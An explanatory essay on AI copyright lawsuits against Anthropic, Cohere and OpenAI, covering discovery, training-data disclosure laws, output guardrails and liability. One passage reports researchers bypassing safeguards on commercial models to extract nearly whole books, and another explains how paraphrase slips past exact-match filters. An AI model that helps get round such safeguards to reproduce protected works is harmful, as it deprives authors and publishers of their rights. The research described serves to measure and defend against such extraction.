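During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must give the other relevant documents, records that a company made for its engineers can become its opponent's evidence. In September 2025 a magistrate judge gave Anthropic three days to hand the Concord I publishers the raw text, extracted text and metadata of its datasets from the two pirate libraries. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had to hand over unredacted briefs from Bartz. A publisher can use metadata such as titles to search millions of files for its songbooks.

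Keeping no records is also risky for a developer, as the litigation against OpenAI shows. In July 2026, according to Copyhype, a group of news publishers led by the New York Times asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They accuse the company of misrepresenting how well it could search its training data and of destroying other important evidence. Whether or not those accusations are true, a developer that can't search its data will struggle to answer a court's questions about it. Deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can also bring penalties, and may lead a jury to assume that the records would have hurt the developer's case.

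Discovery can help developers too. In June 2026 a magistrate judge in New York ordered the news publishers suing Cohere to give it their policies on using AI in their newsrooms (Weld, 2026, *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*). Cohere may hope to show that the publishers use similar tools. That could weaken their argument that AI harms journalism, but it would not answer the accusation that Cohere copied their articles.

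Whether records help depends mostly on what the developer did. Receipts for printed books helped Anthropic in Bartz, but the history of its pirated library cost it $1.5 billion. Records of a careful purchase or an honest legal review can rebut a charge of wilfulness. Records that show a developer knowingly used pirated files will hurt it, but omitting the downloads from its records would not have made them lawful. The downloads may come to light anyway through another lawsuit, as Anthropic's torrenting did.

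Records are also useful before anyone sues, because a developer can act on them. For each source, it would make sense to note:

- the website, dataset or seller that supplied the files, and the date
- the method, such as crawling, purchase or file-sharing
- any licence, and whether it covers training, display or both
- any robots.txt instructions at the time
- the tools that processed the text, and what they removed
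- the models trained on it, and any later deletion

With these notes, a developer could find and remove a doubtful source without discarding the rest of its data. It would also have evidence for arguments it now has to make from memory. For instance, Anthropic says it collected lyrics only as a by-product of gathering public web text, and crawl records would be a good way to test that claim.

A record of lawful purchase won't settle every dispute. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music are suing Anthropic partly for "destructively scanning" physical copies of their music (Law360, *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*), even though Judge Alsup approved much the same practice for books.

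### What developers have to publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required companies that offer new general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's template asks them to name the main public datasets and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They also have to list the web domains that supplied the most text, usually the top 10%, and describe how they respected copyright owners' opt-outs. They do not have to list individual works.

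California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, how it processed them, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data.

Both companies described their data only in broad terms in documents they published in 2025, before California's deadline. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 listed public web text, non-public third-party data, paid contractors' work, data from users who had opted in, and data Anthropic had generated itself. Anthropic also stated that its crawler follows robots.txt. Cohere's technical report on its Command A model listed public web text and code, synthetic data, examples from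 human annotators, and data from specialist vendors. A songwriter or magazine editor could not tell from either description whether the company had used their work.

They will not necessarily learn this from the new laws either. A list of domains might show that a developer had crawled a lyrics website, but not which songs it kept. The Concord II publishers are asking the court to go further and make Anthropic identify each of their lyrics that it trained on, explain how it collected and processed the text, and name any outside companies that supplied it. No court has ordered this, and a developer without detailed records would find it very hard to comply.

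## What can output filters promise, and what liability remains?

A developer with good records can confirm that a lyric was in its training data, but the records won't stop the model from repeating it. Anthropic relies on guardrails to prevent this, and a court order has required it to keep them since January 2025. The order does not decide who is liable if the model outputs a copy anyway.

### What Anthropic agreed to

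The two sides in Concord I signed the agreement on 30 December 2024, and Judge Lee made it an order on 2 January 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must:

- keep the guardrails it already had on its current models and products
- apply consistent guardrails to the text that goes into and comes out of new models and products
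- avoid any change that would "materially diminish the efficacy" of the guardrails, though it may otherwise alter them
- investigate when the publishers report a failure, and answer in writing
- accept the court's authority to enforce the agreement

Suppose Anthropic launches a tool that makes slides, and one of the publishers finds that the tool will put a complete lyric on a slide. The publisher writes to Anthropic, which must respond "expeditiously" and investigate. The publisher has to cooperate, presumably by supplying the request and the slide. If Anthropic finds that its engineers forgot to connect the tool to the lyric filter, it must explain in writing when and how it will fix this. It may instead refuse to act, but it must say so clearly. The publisher can also ask Judge Lee to step in quickly.

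She would then have to apply a standard that sets no numerical threshold. If a filter stopped 98 of 100 test requests before an update and 95 afterwards, Anthropic could argue that its success rate had barely changed, while the publishers could argue that failures had more than doubled.

The agreement sets no deadline for the written answer and does not limit training. The notice procedure covers all the songs the eight publishers control, which they say number in the millions, but it lasts only as long as the case, and other publishers cannot use it.

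Universal said the guardrails amounted to "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved 'guardrails' in Anthropic AI dispute*. The agreement directly contradicts this by stating that nothing in it is an admission of liability or fault by anyone.

### How copyright filters work

The agreement does not describe Anthropic's methods, but developers generally combine three. They train the model to decline requests for full lyrics and offer an alternative, such as a short description of the song. They use classifiers, which are separate models that flag requests for protected text and draft answers that contain it. They also compare the draft with a stored collection of protected works and block it if too many consecutive words match.

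Exact matching reliably catches straightforward copies but misses paraphrase. A filter that looks for eight matching words in a row would catch "Twinkle, twinkle, little star, how I wonder what you are" but miss "Sparkle, sparkle, tiny star, I keep asking what you are", because the longest run the two lines share is "what you are". Lowering the limit to three words would catch the imitation, but it would also flag a great deal of ordinary English.

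A classifier can recognise output that resembles a protected work, but it will miss some copying and block some lawful uses, which may include a parody or a teacher's short quotation. Exact matching requires the developer to hold the text it wants to block, so a song missing from the collection gets through.

Output filters leave memorised text inside the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much text a model can memorise. They gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely each model was to continue with the next 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, exactly as printed. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to do this at least half the time. The figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff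 against Meta. Famous texts appear on many web pages and so recur in training data, and hit songs probably carry the same risk of being memorised.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues then tested four commercial products in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the same Harry Potter book nearly word for word, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. The researchers had to bypass safeguards on the other two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reproduced 95.8% of the book, and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before refusing to continue. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures do not describe current products, but they show that a model can refuse an ordinary request for a book while still holding nearly all of it.

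Ordinary users seem to receive copies far less often. According to filings in the news publishers' litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, 20 million chat logs contained 24 instances of verbatim reproduction (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million-article copyright case*). At that rate, about one in 830,000, a billion chats would still produce about 1,200 verbatim copies. The count also excludes close paraphrases.

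### Who makes the copy?

Direct infringement requires that the defendant itself cause the copying, which lawyers call volitional conduct. The owner of a self-service photocopier does not usually infringe directly when a customer copies a book on it. Anthropic treats Claude much like that photocopier when it argues that the user makes the copy.

The publishers reply that Anthropic chose the training data and built the system that returns it. They rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, a case about property photographs in which the Ninth Circuit treated selecting material or instigating its copying as volitional. Concord Music Group also points out that Claude gave lyrics to users who had not asked for them, and argues that those users should not be punished as the infringers.

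The photocopier comparison only partly helps Anthropic, because a photocopier customer brings the book, while someone who asks Claude for a song may supply only the title and get the words from the model. Anthropic's argument is more plausible when the user asks for a song by name than when the user asks for new lyrics and gets existing ones. In November 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for ChatGPT's reproduction of German song lyrics, but American judges do not have to follow that ruling.

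Anthropic also objects that the publishers' investigators prompted many of the examples. The publishers cite earlier cases in which supplying a copy to the owner's agent counted as infringement. They also cite Anthropic's records of Claude giving lyrics to users, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*. Those records matter more than the investigators' tests because they show what happened in normal use. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (2025) notes that the English judge in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* gave investigators' results less weight for this reason.

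### Why the publishers dropped their secondary claims

Judge Lee dismissed the Concord I publishers' secondary claims in March 2025 because they had not shown that other users infringed or that Anthropic knew about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025). Those claims were the publishers' fallback if users, rather than Anthropic, make the copies.

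The publishers then cited the guardrails as evidence that Anthropic knew of infringement. They alleged that Anthropic had built them after finding specific lyrics in Claude's answers, that each blocked request alerted the company, and that it had studied cases in which the guardrails failed. In October 2025 Judge Lee found these allegations sufficient for the contributory claim to proceed. She also allowed the vicarious claim, which rested partly on the allegation that Anthropic earns money each time a user requests a lyric (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California).

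On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court changed the test for contributory infringement. Record companies had won a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox for failing to deal with customers who pirated music. SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that all nine justices sided with Cox, though two did not join the majority's reasoning. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a copyright owner can now prove the necessary intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service "tailored to infringement".

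Evidence that Anthropic knew about particular lyrics and kept Claude running no longer meets that test. On 20 April the publishers dropped both secondary claims "with prejudice", so they cannot refile them (Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026)). Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) calls *Cox* the likely reason.

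*Cox* explains why the publishers dropped their contributory claim, but not why they dropped the vicarious one. The Supreme Court reviewed only contributory liability, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, so the vicarious claim could have continued. The publishers may have wanted a simpler case. Two days before the ruling, they asked for summary judgment on direct infringement and fair use and left out the secondary claims. Those claims also fit awkwardly with their main argument, since they treat users as the ones who copy. Dropping them was risky because, if Judge Lee now accepts that users make the copies, the publishers have no other infringement claim over Claude's outputs in Concord I.

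### Copied articles and close summaries

The news publishers suing Cohere can still pursue more claims. On 13 November 2025, Judge McMahon denied Cohere's request to dismiss the publishers' secondary and trademark claims and the part of their direct claim that concerned summaries.

The publishers attached 75 sample outputs, filling 125 pages. They said 50 contained verbatim copies and the other 25 mixed copying with close paraphrase. Cohere replied that facts are free to use and that Command put them into new sentences. McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, agreed that facts are free to use but said the publishers had plausibly alleged that Command took their wording too.

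Suppose an article reports that a council voted 7–2 to close a library, "ending a quarrel that had outlived three mayors". Anyone may repeat the vote, but a summary that includes the phrase about the mayors copies some of the writer's expression, and one that also follows the article's order and style copies more. Cohere suggested that copying about a fifth of an article is generally permissible. Judge McMahon declined to decide the matter by counting words, because it depends on which parts a summary copies as well as how much.

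Her ruling offers less guidance on summaries than it seems to. Her main example was Command's alleged near-copy of the New Yorker article, which few people would call a summary. ChatGPT Is Eating the World suggests that Cohere may instead have been defending summaries written in fresh words. Whether such a summary infringes remains open, even if it is so detailed that readers skip the article.

The secondary claims look less secure than they did in November 2025. Judge McMahon asked whether Cohere knew or had reason to know of its users' infringement, a test that *Cox* has since replaced. The publishers' better argument now is inducement. They say Cohere advertised Command as a way to "access the latest news" and pre-filled its free demo with a request for a news summary. Cohere answers that encouraging people to follow the news does not encourage them to infringe. The publishers also allege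 that Cohere designed Command to deliver copies of their articles, which could satisfy either part of the *Cox* test if they prove it. Their vicarious claim does not depend on *Cox*.

Cohere can also cite a 2008 Second Circuit decision about remote video recorders, which held that the customer who pressed "record", not the cable company, made the copy. But that customer chose which programme to copy, whereas the news publishers allege that Command delivers their articles even to people who ask only about a topic.

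### Why retrieval needs different controls

If a model has memorised a lyric, the developer can filter it from the output or train a new model without it. Retrieved articles are easier to control because the developer can stop fetching them. It can obey robots.txt, respect paywalls and fetch only from publishers that have licensed this use. If a licence ends, the developer can stop using that publisher's articles at once by removing the publisher from the search and deleting any stored copies.

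Retrieval also makes exact matching easier. Because the software supplies the article to the model, it can compare the answer with that article without needing a collection of every protected work. It can limit the length of quotations and send the reader to the original for the rest.

A filter that checks only the answer would still miss some copies. The Under the Hood feature in Cohere's Command lets users open the documents behind an answer. The publishers allege that it shows their articles in full, including those behind paywalls. A developer could avoid this by showing links instead, but software would still have copied the article before the model wrote its answer. Whether fair use covers that earlier copy is undecided. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that news publishers suing the two companies argue it does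 not. The publishers in that case also deny giving the companies an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct.

Turning retrieval off creates a different problem, because the model can then invent articles under publishers' names. Such articles led to the trademark claims. Trademark law forbids using someone's name in a way likely to confuse buyers about who made a product. Cohere argued that it used the names only to identify what the user had requested. Judge McMahon doubted this defence but left it for later. She accepted the publishers' comparison with a company that puts Chanel's name on handbags Chanel did not make.

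A copyright filter can't catch an invented article because there is no original for the text to match. A better control is to have the system report that it can't find the article, and to block it from attributing text to a publisher without a source.

### Do guardrails help the developer in court?

Guardrails probably help developers most in defending the use of books for training. Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz* concerned a product whose filters stopped infringing copies from reaching users, which made it easier to distinguish between learning from books and supplying copies of them. A developer with effective filters can make the same distinction. ChatGPT Is Eating the World argues that filters should also matter when judges weigh investigators' evidence, since a copy that only a skilled investigator can obtain reveals little about normal use.

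Output filters do much less about copies that have already reached users. The Concord I publishers call Anthropic's guardrails an "after-the-fact" measure, which implies that Anthropic could have prevented the earlier outputs. Anthropic says it has long used guardrails and later strengthened them (PayAuthors). Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later precaution to prove fault, but allow its use to show that the precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

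Filter records can show that a developer knew about copying. That knowledge no longer proves contributory infringement, but it may still help to prove wilfulness. A working filter also shows that the developer can stop copying, which is one of the two things a vicarious claim requires. Running without filters would be a poor way to avoid these risks, because it would produce more copies and weaken the developer's defence.

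No filter deals with every kind of output in these suits, and some of the disputed outputs copy nothing a filter could match.

| Output | Main legal theory | What a filter can catch | What is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim lyric | Direct infringement | Most exact copies of songs in its collection | Whether Anthropic or the user makes the copy |
| Mash-up of existing lyrics | Direct infringement, as an unlicensed adaptation | Long copied passages, but fewer short ones | Whether a mash-up can be fair use, as Judge Lee suggested it might |
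| New lyric | Market dilution, as an argument against fair use for training | Nothing, if it copies no protected text | Whether dilution counts |
| Copied article | Direct infringement; secondary liability for users' copying | Most exact copies, by comparison with the retrieved article | Whether retrieval is fair use, and which secondary claims survive *Cox* |
| Close summary | The same claims, if it takes the article's expression | Copied phrases and some close paraphrase | How much wording and structure a summary may take |
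| Invented article with a publisher's name | Trademark infringement and false designation of origin | A publisher's name on text that has no source | Whether users are likely to be confused, and whether Cohere may use the names to identify what a user requested |
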